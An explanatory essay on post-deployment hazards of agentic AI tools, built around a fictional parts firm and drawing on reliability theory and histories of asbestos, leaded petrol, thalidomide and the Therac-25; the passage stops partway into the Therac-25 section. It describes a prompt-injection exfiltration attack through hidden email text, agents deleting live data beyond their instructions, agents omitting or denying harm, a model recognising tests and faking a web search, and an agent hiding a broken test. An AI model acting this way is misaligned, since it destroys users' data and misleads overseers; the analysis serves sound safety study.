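# Adoption of agentic AI tools and the hazards that emerge after deployment

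## What agentic tools are and how organisations take them up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A tool is any function that the program lets the model use, such as a command line, a mailbox, a web browser or a payment service. There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, and the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* compares the definitions in use. Organisations use agents to write software, answer customers, search internal records and process forms. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found agents in use in 26 fields, most often in finance, technology and corporate services.

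Some of the harm that agents do is discovered only after an organisation has deployed them. Part of the cause is often in the organisation's own systems, such as a forgotten settings file or an account with too many permissions. Testing the model alone would not reveal these problems.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex, a coding agent from the AI company OpenAI, works. Tarnfield Parts, a firm invented here to illustrate the process, sells spare parts for farm machinery through its website and employs 80 people, two of them programmers. One programmer asks a coding agent to fix the site's search, which fails when a customer types a part number with a hyphen.

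The agent first assembles a prompt, the text sent to the model, from standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the programmer's request. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening the file that contains the search code. If the model requests a tool call, the agent runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model may then request an edit to the file, then a test run, then another edit because a test failed. The cycle ends when the model returns a message to the programmer without requesting another tool call.

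The loop that runs an agent needs little code. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the complete loop of a research prototype takes 18 lines. What an agent can do depends on the model and on the tools and permissions that somebody connects to it. An agent with a read-only copy of Tarnfield's catalogue can do little damage, but the same agent with the password to the live order database can delete every order.

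Nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, because the agent uses the result of each action to decide what to do next. A fixed script runs the same steps whatever happens, and this difference is central to the definition of an agent in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). When a long job nears the maximum length of the prompt, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and any agent that does this may lose an early instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant, built on the agent software OpenClaw, that lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions and then deleted more than 200 emails.

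A plain chatbot only returns text. If Tarnfield's stock clerk asks one for a spreadsheet formula and the formula is wrong, the stock sheet doesn't change until she pastes the formula in. She may paste it without reading it, but she has a chance to catch the error. An agent with access to the sheet can insert the wrong formula before anyone sees it, unless someone has arranged a check. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that existing legal rules tend to assume that a human user stands between an AI system and its effects, and that agents break this assumption.

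### Developer and deployer

The developer builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Tarnfield is a deployer, and the AI company whose coding agent it rents is the developer. If a Tarnfield programmer writes his own loop around a rented model, Tarnfield also becomes the developer of the agent, though not of the model. This is common among larger users. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software, and 17 relied on closed models from outside companies.

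Tarnfield therefore doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer has never seen Tarnfield's databases. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it cannot reliably tell which requests from its business customers belong to the same piece of work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen such knowledge gaps between developers and deployers.

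### Five stages at one firm

Many organisations limit what agents can do on their own. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The teams they interviewed described agents that could read but not write, or that worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the real system. Those answers date from April to November 2025, and models have improved a good deal since, so organisations may have loosened these limits. Tarnfield goes through every stage of adoption in a fairly typical order, though real firms skip stages or take two at once.

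First, one programmer tries the agent for a month on his own laptop, using a copy of the website's code and made-up orders. The possible harm is small, mostly wasted time and bad code in a copy he will throw away, and he can notice most of it because he watches every step.

But the copy already contains a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm. The site's automated tests erase and rebuild the table of orders, and an old settings file points those tests at the live shop's database. Both programmers know to change the setting before they run the tests, but neither has written this down. Because the laptop has no password for the live database, the hazard stays latent, meaning that it exists but has not yet caused harm. The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) likewise counts elements of an AI system's operating context among its hazards, along with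 elements of its design and training.

Firms can also learn little from a successful trial about how an agent will perform in a different setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money, then tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO". The new version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

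Tarnfield next lets the agent read the live order records and support mailbox and draft replies from them. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. Tarnfield's agent could now disclose such data, for example by putting one customer's address into a reply to another. The clerk who checks the drafts might catch the error, and if she missed it, the customer who opens the email might notice.

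Outsiders can now reach the agent too. A message to the support mailbox could contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to collect recent customers' details and add them to the web address of an image. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. It can work even if the agent has read-only access. Wang and colleagues describe four attacks in which the product displayed an image in the agent's reply and, by fetching that image, sent the data to the attacker without a click. At Tarnfield nothing would be missing afterwards, so the first person to notice might be a customer who gets a suspicious phone call.

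At the third stage the agent receives standing credentials, meaning its own account, which works at any hour without a person logging in. It can change orders, issue refunds and publish code, so deletions, wrong payments and outages become possible. Tarnfield still uses approval prompts, which are requests for a person to confirm an action before it runs. One afternoon the agent asks to run the tests. The programmer sees the name of the live database in the request, refuses it, corrects the setting for that session and tells nobody.

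That was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody stopped it or by chance. Perset and Aranda class near misses as hazards, but separating the two terms is useful in practice because the hazard here, the shared database, was still there the morning after a near miss that was over in a minute.

The programmers answer dozens of prompts a day, nearly all for harmless actions, and Tarnfield eventually switches on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without a person confirming each action. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them used it in over 40%.

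Two weeks later the second programmer asks for a small change to the search. The agent makes the change, runs the tests to check its work, and wipes the live orders. This is an incident, an event in which an agent's action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. It is also a failure without an attacker, because the agent was doing its ordinary task and nobody was trying to mislead it. Replit's coding agent similarly deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, and most of the real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued also involved no attacker. Tarnfield's warehouse staff notice first, when they arrive to find no orders to pack. The agent's closing message may not help, since Wang and colleagues saw agents omit or deny harm they had just caused.

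Tarnfield restores the orders from a backup, gives the tests their own database and keeps the agent. Over the following year, other work comes to depend on it. The agent's nightly stock count feeds the packing list, the purchase orders and the monthly accounts, and the clerk who used to reconcile the stock by hand moves to another job. An error in the count now affects people who never use the agent, and an interruption stops the warehouse. The model's developer can cause an interruption unintentionally. Pan and colleagues report that newer models sometimes broke working agents, so teams had to keep the old model running alongside the new one. The people in a position to notice a wrong count are far removed from the agent, such as a buyer who wonders why he has ordered so many bearings or an accountant who finds a gap at the end of the year.

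### Sudden and slow harm

The lost orders, a disclosed customer list and a morning when the website is down are all sudden harms. In each case, one action or a short series of actions does the damage at a definite time, and a log may record it. "Sudden" refers only to how the harm begins, so a stolen customer list can circulate for months before Tarnfield hears of it.

Slow harm does not happen at a single moment. Programmers who seldom touch the search code may lose the ability to repair it unaided. The code may get worse, as the agent writes a fourth version of a function that already exists in three places. The clerk who checks draft replies has found 300 good ones in a row and starts to skim. None of this would appear in an incident log, and each change could have other causes, because over the same year Tarnfield also hired a junior programmer and doubled its catalogue. To learn whether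 the agent caused the changes, the firm would need measurements from before it started using the agent, or a comparison with similar people who work without one.

Perset and Aranda's definitions recognise that small incidents can add up to a serious one and that harm can occur over time. But someone has to report the first small incident, and skimming a draft does not look like one. Skimming is also a hazard in itself, because gradual harm can lead to sudden harm, as when a clerk who no longer reads closely lets the next misdirected address go out.

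### The evidence and the questions it can answer

After the deletion, Tarnfield's director asks how often such things happen. The answer depends on which tasks are counted. Over a year of ordinary use, there was one deletion in 2,000 tasks, a rate of 0.05%. But only 20 of those tasks ran the tests with the live password available, which makes the rate for those tasks 5%. A programmer about to run the tests again needs the 5% figure.

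Usage records, the logs that developers and deployers keep, can supply the denominators needed to calculate rates, on a scale that no survey could match. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls and used its own model, Claude, to classify them. Of these, 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic could not tell from the records whether a given action was real or simulated, or whether a person later reviewed the result.

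Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn things that logs don't record, such as why a team keeps an agent read-only. But respondents can report only what they have noticed, and they may not be typical. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks, and they present their results as evidence of how teams approach the work rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

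Case reports show that a failure can happen, and often who found it. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody reports the uneventful days. They are also unreliable about causes and even details. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected. To test a reported cause, the team rebuilds the incident offline and runs agents on it and on a matched control, a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. For Tarnfield, the tests would share the live database in one copy but not in the other. If agents wipe the orders only when the database is shared, sharing it is a cause. Other methods are needed to find out how many firms have such a database.

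To study harms that develop slowly, researchers need experiments that compare the skill or code of people who work with an agent and people who work without one. The results apply to the people, tasks and months studied, and may not apply to a firm that has depended on agents for five years. Theory can suggest why a hazard might stay hidden until a tool is in use, and therefore where to look, but researchers need other evidence to show that those reasons apply. The history of asbestos or thalidomide can show how long a harm went unrecognised and who first recognised it, but it cannot provide a failure rate for software.

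## Theories of why hazards appear only after deployment

An agent with a clean test record can still fail more often than people expect. Suppose Tarnfield's programmers give a new agent 1,000 jobs in a test copy of the shop and nothing goes wrong. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record over n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5% to find the highest failure rate that still fits the record reasonably well, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, or about 0.3% for 1,000 jobs.

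If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% bound on its rate is approximately 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this approximation to surgeons, some of whom were claiming series of keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. It works for more than about 30 cases.

If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A company that ran the same agent 50,000 times a day could have 150 failures a day without contradicting the test. It might also have none, because the true rate may be far below the bound. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the company would need 150,000 test runs without a failure.

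*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating the ceiling as an estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a clerk at Tarnfield gets one refund in 1,000 wrong, and the agent has handled 1,000 without an error. A cautious manager who uses the 0.3% ceiling as the agent's error rate will keep the clerk on the job, although the record slightly favours the agent. The paper recommends using everything already known about the event, along with the full range of uncertainty.

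Like a failure rate, the bound depends on which runs count. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule separately to age and sex groups. If the agent had the password to the live database in only 40 of Tarnfield's 1,000 test runs, the bound for that kind of run is 7.5%. A run is "clean" only if somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A test that checks only whether the search box works will pass an agent that fixed the search but also emptied a database table.

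### When use differs from the tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the jobs in use come from the same mix as the jobs in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish failures that a test misses because it is too small from failures it misses because real requests differ from those in the test. They address the first kind. A request that gets a safe answer once may occasionally get a harmful one, so they put the same request to a model many times or computed the probability of a bad answer directly. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest requests in a small set to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The models they used are now old, and their method assumes that the larger set has the same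 mix of requests as the small one.

Some hazards may appear only after deployment because organisations often haven't tested agents on the work they will do. *AlphaEval* (2026) took 94 tasks from companies that use agents in their core business. Leading agents did markedly worse on these tasks than on research benchmarks, and the best setup averaged 64.41. Newer models may do better, but many deployers couldn't check this beforehand. Of the teams that Pan and colleagues studied in depth, 75% had no set of test tasks and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, so much of their testing happened after deployment.

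A model may also be able to tell a test from real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work as tests or genuine conversations. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real traffic. The clues were often crude, such as an exam-style question. This ability makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, although recognising a test when asked doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one.

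The same researchers tried a more realistic test. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method had correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. In one case, though, it greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 in every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the real product. They also note that a sample of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million.

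Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. One job can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files, databases and outside services that keep changing. Rebuilding all of that may be impossible, and running an untested model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. When it had a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, a judge model misclassified the simulated responses as real 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But the researchers chose coding jobs by OpenAI staff for which they had the complete code. The problem with Tarnfield's old settings file would appear in such a replay only if someone had copied both the file and the database it pointed to.

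### Unexplained parts and their interactions

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain gives a reason to doubt that better tests will close this gap. In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), he uses the title phrase for what people take on when they use answers that work before anyone can explain why. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody explained how it worked until 1995. Zittrain accepts that this debt is often worth taking on, but people without an explanation can't easily predict what will happen in an unusual situation. Students at MIT made a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle from every angle, which nobody would have expected from its good record on ordinary pictures.

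The debt grows when systems interact. Zittrain describes two booksellers on Amazon whose software set prices automatically. One always charged 99.83% of the other's price, and the other always charged 127.059% of the first one's. Each rule makes commercial sense alone, but together they raise the price by about 27% a round, enough to take a $50 book past $1 million after 42 rounds. The actual book, a work on the genetics of flies, reached $1.7 million. Zittrain's argument suggests that agents can fail on odd inputs and when they interact with other systems, even if each system passed its own tests. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten agents form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs. Zittrain expects firms to build machine learning into larger systems and forget about it, as builders did with asbestos.

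The main objection is that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Doctors manage unexplained drugs reasonably well with trials and follow-up. A note about the settings file would have prevented Tarnfield's lost orders, without any theory of neural networks. Zittrain's separate term for hasty changes that make a system harder to manage, technical debt, fits that case better. His argument is strongest where someone has to predict how a model will behave in an untried situation.

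The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that well-understood parts can produce baffling accidents. The book starts with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The main pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left the valves on their pipes closed. A relief valve then stuck open, while a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent, not whether it had closed. The operators believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was minor and familiar, but nobody had foreseen the combination.

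Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system, complex interactions and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't readily see. When coupling is tight, one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene. Perrow calls accidents in systems with both properties "normal", meaning that they are bound to happen eventually, even if rarely. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact. There is also no good way to organise the work, because surprises require people on the spot to use their judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders at once.

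Tarnfield's nightly stock count has both properties. If a supplier starts selling bearings in boxes of ten, the agent may count each box as one bearing. The purchasing software then registers a shortage and orders more, and the supplier's own agent treats the large order as a sign of rising demand and raises the price. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes the same pattern on a global scale, with agents at cloud firms, power companies and trading platforms each responding sensibly to the one before. That scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a cascade is. But Perrow's theory does make a prediction that firms could check. The same counting error should cost less at a firm that waits a day before sending purchase orders, because the delay loosens the coupling.

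Researchers at Berkeley disputed Perrow's pessimism after studying organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Crews trained constantly and backed one another up. They followed the chain of command in quiet periods but deferred to whoever knew most in busy ones, and even the most junior sailor could halt a landing. If this account is right, an organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement, which Perrow thought impossible.

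*The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons, compares the two theories. No weapon had gone off by accident, as the Berkeley group might have predicted, but Sagan found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The safety system had produced the danger, much as Perrow would expect.

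Neither side can settle the matter by pointing to years without a disaster, because n years without one are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an annual rate as high as about 3/n. The more practical difficulty for users of agents is that an organisation whose model changes several times a year has less chance to build the kind of skill that aircraft carrier crews develop by drilling for years on equipment that changes slowly.

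### Growing used to a machine that works

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes engineers who got used to warning signs they understood, whereas Perrow's operators were confused by their instruments. The space shuttle's booster rockets were designed so that hot gas would never damage the rubber rings sealing their joints. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had. They investigated, concluded that enough margin remained, recorded the damage as an acceptable risk and carried on. Later damage fell within what they had already accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, nobody needed to break a rule, because each step went through the official review and had a written technical justification.

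The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight. Even if the 24 earlier flights had been fair samples of later ones, they would have ruled out only loss rates above about 12%. They were not fair samples, because the air temperature at *Challenger*'s final launch was about 2°C and the coldest previous launch had been at about 12°C.

Vaughan's account implies that organisations will relax their limits on agents after each uneventful stretch, with a sensible reason every time. Tarnfield's switch from approval prompts to auto-approve is an example, and experienced users of coding agents also rely less on prompts. Stronger evidence would be organisations loosening limits even after a near miss, because people took the fact that somebody caught it as proof that the safeguards work.

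Critics of this account point to the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold and their managers overruled them. The critics attribute that decision to ordinary pressure from above. Vaughan replies that the managers were applying the usual standards of proof, which the engineers' incomplete data didn't meet. A more general difficulty is that people who stop worrying about a warning are sometimes right, and to them this feels the same as normalising deviance. A programmer who has approved 2,000 harmless requests to read a file has good evidence about reading files but has learned almost nothing about requests to delete a table. If he turns on a single setting that approves both, he is relying on his experience with file reads to approve deletions.

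Even an alert person may be unable to help. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) discusses industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator stands by to take over. She observes that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest. The operator is usually left to watch for rare faults and deal with them, and automation makes the operator worse at both tasks.

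Skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may take over as a beginner, when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. He also lacks a current picture of the plant, which operators who ran a plant by hand would get by coming in a quarter to half an hour before their shift. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. If the firm installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, he can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

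Her remedies apply fairly directly to agentic AI tools. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Similarly, Tarnfield's programmers could repair some part of the search themselves each month. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. A coding agent that works around a broken test without reporting it creates the same problem.

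Bainbridge's argument applies less well to work without time pressure. She wrote about plants and aircraft, where an operator may have only minutes or seconds to respond, and concluded that people who aren't rushed can be impressive problem solvers. A programmer can spend an afternoon reviewing an agent's code before publishing it, but nobody can review refunds in advance if an agent issues them on its own. People risk losing their skills in both cases. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields that depend heavily on technology to trace where the ironies Bainbridge described persist.

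### Discovery after the tool has settled in

An organisation may find a tool hard to change by the time it notices a hazard. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily alter a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, other things depend on it, and altering it has become slow and expensive. He gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem.

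At Tarnfield, the agent has become hard to remove because other work depends on it. In the first month, one programmer could simply have stopped using it. After a year, removing it from the stock count would disrupt everything that relies on the count. Collingridge's dilemma thus suggests that organisations will respond to hazards discovered late by adding checks around an agent more often than by removing it.

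The dilemma is weaker for software, because a developer can change a model for every customer in a day. This makes some hazards much easier to fix than a badly designed road network. But the developer can't change what its customers have built on the model, which a quick change may break, as some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had found. People also know more at the start than the dilemma implies. Security researchers had described prompt injection well before most firms connected an agent to a mailbox.

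Genus and Stirling (2018) remark in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma more often than they engage with Collingridge's reasoning. He expected people to make mistakes about a new technology, but he didn't conclude that control is hopeless. He wanted them to choose options that would let them discover a mistake early and correct it cheaply. For Tarnfield, that could mean keeping the manual stock count in working order for a year, though this would reduce the savings that justified the agent.

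### Trial and error or precaution

If some hazards appear only in use, people have to use the tool to find them. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky favored a permissive approach to new technology for this reason. He argued that nobody can list a technology's dangers beforehand, so money spent guarding against particular predicted dangers is often wasted, while small trials reveal the actual dangers before they grow. In his view, societies do better to invest in resilience, the general ability to cope with trouble once it appears, and the wealth and knowledge that new technology brings are a large part of that ability. Refusing a technology also harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a drug, but they are hard to count because nobody can identify them.

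The 3/n bound supports him on one point. No amount of testing can satisfy a regulator who demands proof that an agent is harmless, because the bound never reaches zero.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations need time to change how they work and are slowest where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to learn. They too recommend resilience, including incident reporting and safeguards at the places where people use AI, over restricting who may have it. They also argue that deployers can control an unreliable system with familiar methods such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, without first making the model itself trustworthy. They would be right in Tarnfield's case, since a separate test database would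 have saved the orders whatever the model did.

The strongest case for precaution starts from what trial and error requires. People learn from an error only if they see it, connect it with its cause and can still recover. A stolen customer list fails the last condition, because restoring a backup does not remove the thief's copy. Harm that develops slowly may go unnoticed or never be traced to its cause. If a fault takes a year to show and the number of firms using the tool doubles every four months, eight times as many firms will have the fault by the time the first one finds it. If they all rent the same model, they may also fail together, in which case their trials are not the small, separate experiments that Wildavsky had in mind. The people harmed may be customers who never agreed to take part.

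The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument more precise in 1974. When a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, waiting is valuable in itself because it preserves the ability to use that information. A project whose expected benefits slightly exceed its costs may therefore still be worth delaying. Tarnfield could do this without banning agents, by letting one draft refunds now and waiting to let it send them. Wildavsky would answer that delay can also be irreversible, and that much of the information will never arrive if everyone waits for it.

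Much of the disagreement between advocates of trial and error and advocates of precaution is about how soon harm shows, how far it has spread by then and how much of it people can undo. Trial and error would gain support if deployers usually caught new kinds of failure themselves while the damage was small, and if the failure rate for a given kind of task fell as firms gained experience. Precaution would gain support if the first known case of a failure was often already severe, if outsiders usually found it, or if firms kept repeating failures that others had published. Incident reports alone aren't enough to settle this, because people seldom report small failures that they fix quickly. A registry would contain mostly serious first cases even if Wildavsky were right, so a fair test also needs usage records that include unreported failures.

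## How the harms of asbestos, leaded petrol, thalidomide and the Therac-25 came to light

Advocates of precaution often cite products that governments restricted only after years of harm. Asbestos, leaded petrol, the drug thalidomide and the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, are among the best documented. The records of each case show why people adopted the product, who first warned about it, who held the evidence, how long action took and what removal cost.

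### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into fine, strong fibres. It doesn't burn, it insulates well and it was cheap. By the mid-twentieth century, manufacturers were putting it into ships, boilers, brake linings, ceiling tiles and cement pipes. Much of its appeal was that it protected people from fire.

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A year later Montague Murray, a London doctor, examined a man of 33 who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said he was the only survivor of the ten people who had worked in the room where he started. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government committee on industrial diseases, but the committee did not add asbestos to the list of causes for which workers could claim compensation.

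The first thorough count of lung disease among asbestos workers came in 1930. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector of factories, examined 363 workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them, and in about four in five of those with 20 years or more in the industry. Hardly anyone with less than five years had the disease, so a firm that checked its new workers after three years would have concluded that its factory was safe. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they covered factories that made asbestos products and left out most of the people who installed those products.

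Companies held much of the later evidence. American asbestos manufacturers paid for research at the Saranac Laboratory in New York State and controlled its publication. In 1935 one company's president wrote to another's lawyer that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are". When the epidemiologist Richard Doll found in 1955 that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had about ten times the usual risk of lung cancer, the factory's owner tried to stop him publishing.

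Lung cancer has other causes, chiefly smoking, which made its link to asbestos easier to dispute. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, is very rare in people who have never been exposed to asbestos. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and two colleagues described 33 cases from a mining district in South Africa. Some of the patients had never worked in a mine but had lived near one, often as children.

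Mesothelioma usually appears 30 to 40 years after exposure to asbestos. In 1999 Britain banned the last type of asbestos in use, and about 2,500 people a year were still dying of the disease there in the 2010s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that 730,000 Americans had filed asbestos claims by 2002, costing companies and insurers about $70 billion. A British parliamentary committee reported in 2022 that some 300,000 non-domestic buildings still contained asbestos, and proposed removing it over 40 years. Owners often leave it in place because careless removal releases the fibres.

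### Leaded petrol

In early car engines, some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment, a fault called knock that limited the engines' power. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found in December 1921 that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevented knock. Ethanol worked too, but only in much larger quantities. Leaded petrol went on sale in Ohio in February 1923.

By then William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, had warned that lead dust would collect along busy roads. In October 1924 five workers died and more than 30 fell ill at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. Several had hallucinations and convulsions, and newspapers reported the deaths within days.

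The manufacturer suspended sales of leaded petrol in 1925 while a government panel examined 252 men in Ohio, many of whom worked with cars. The panel reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to pay for further research. The government did not fund the research, and sales resumed.

Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on the subject for the next four decades. He was medical adviser to the company that sold the additive, and the industry funded his laboratory. Kehoe argued that people naturally carry some lead and that it does no harm below a certain level. He supported this with measurements from Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but had lead in their bodies. However, the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so Kehoe had compared one exposed group with another.

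Clair Patterson, a geochemist, found a better comparison while measuring lead in rocks to calculate the age of the Earth. Lead from his surroundings contaminated nearly every sample. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues later used old layers of Greenland ice to measure how much lead the air had contained before there were cars.

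In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared children in Massachusetts by the amount of lead in their milk teeth. Those with the most lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test than those with the least. No doctor could diagnose a loss of four points in one child, but it matters across a whole population. If scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70. Lowering everyone's score by four points raises that share to about 4.2%.

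The US Environmental Protection Agency began to reduce lead in petrol in 1973, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which cut other pollution. The average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. In 1985 the agency estimated that a stricter limit would cost refiners about $600 million the next year, less than a tenth of the expected benefits. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling it in 2021. Replacing the fuel was fairly cheap, but much of the lead is still in the soil.

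### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. Barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, killed people who took too many, but thalidomide apparently did not. The company advertised it as safe, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness.

From 1959, doctors told thalidomide's manufacturer that patients taking the drug had numbness and pain in their hands and feet. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the American application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read about this nerve damage and kept asking the American distributor for better evidence about it. She had not predicted birth defects, but her requests kept the drug off the American market until doctors elsewhere had discovered that it caused them.

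Meanwhile, clinics in several countries were seeing babies whose hands or feet grew almost directly from the trunk. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, asked the mothers what they had taken and came to suspect thalidomide. He telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961, a newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and the company withdrew the drug at once. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride had noticed the same connection. He wrote to *The Lancet* that about 1.5% of babies normally have some abnormality, but that he was seeing severe ones in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide.

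The birth defect that thalidomide caused was rare enough to stand out. A hospital with 1,000 births a year would expect about 15 babies with some abnormality, and the staff would not find a sixteenth unusual. But two babies in one year with a defect that most doctors never see would make them look for a cause. Even so, it took four years to recognise that thalidomide was responsible, and the drug injured more than 10,000 children.

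Other sedatives were available, so patients lost little when thalidomide was withdrawn. News of the danger still spread slowly. Canada withdrew the drug only in March 1962, and Japan only in September. Families bore most of the cost, though Grünenthal agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks in compensation. Many governments then set up systems for monitoring drugs. Thalidomide later returned under strict controls as a treatment for complications of leprosy and for a blood cancer.

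### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated tumours with radiation. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed its history from lawsuits and government files. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), sold it from late 1982, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. It was smaller than its predecessor, the Therac-20, and could give two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours, it spread a weak beam of electrons over the skin. For deeper ones, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a metal target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam.

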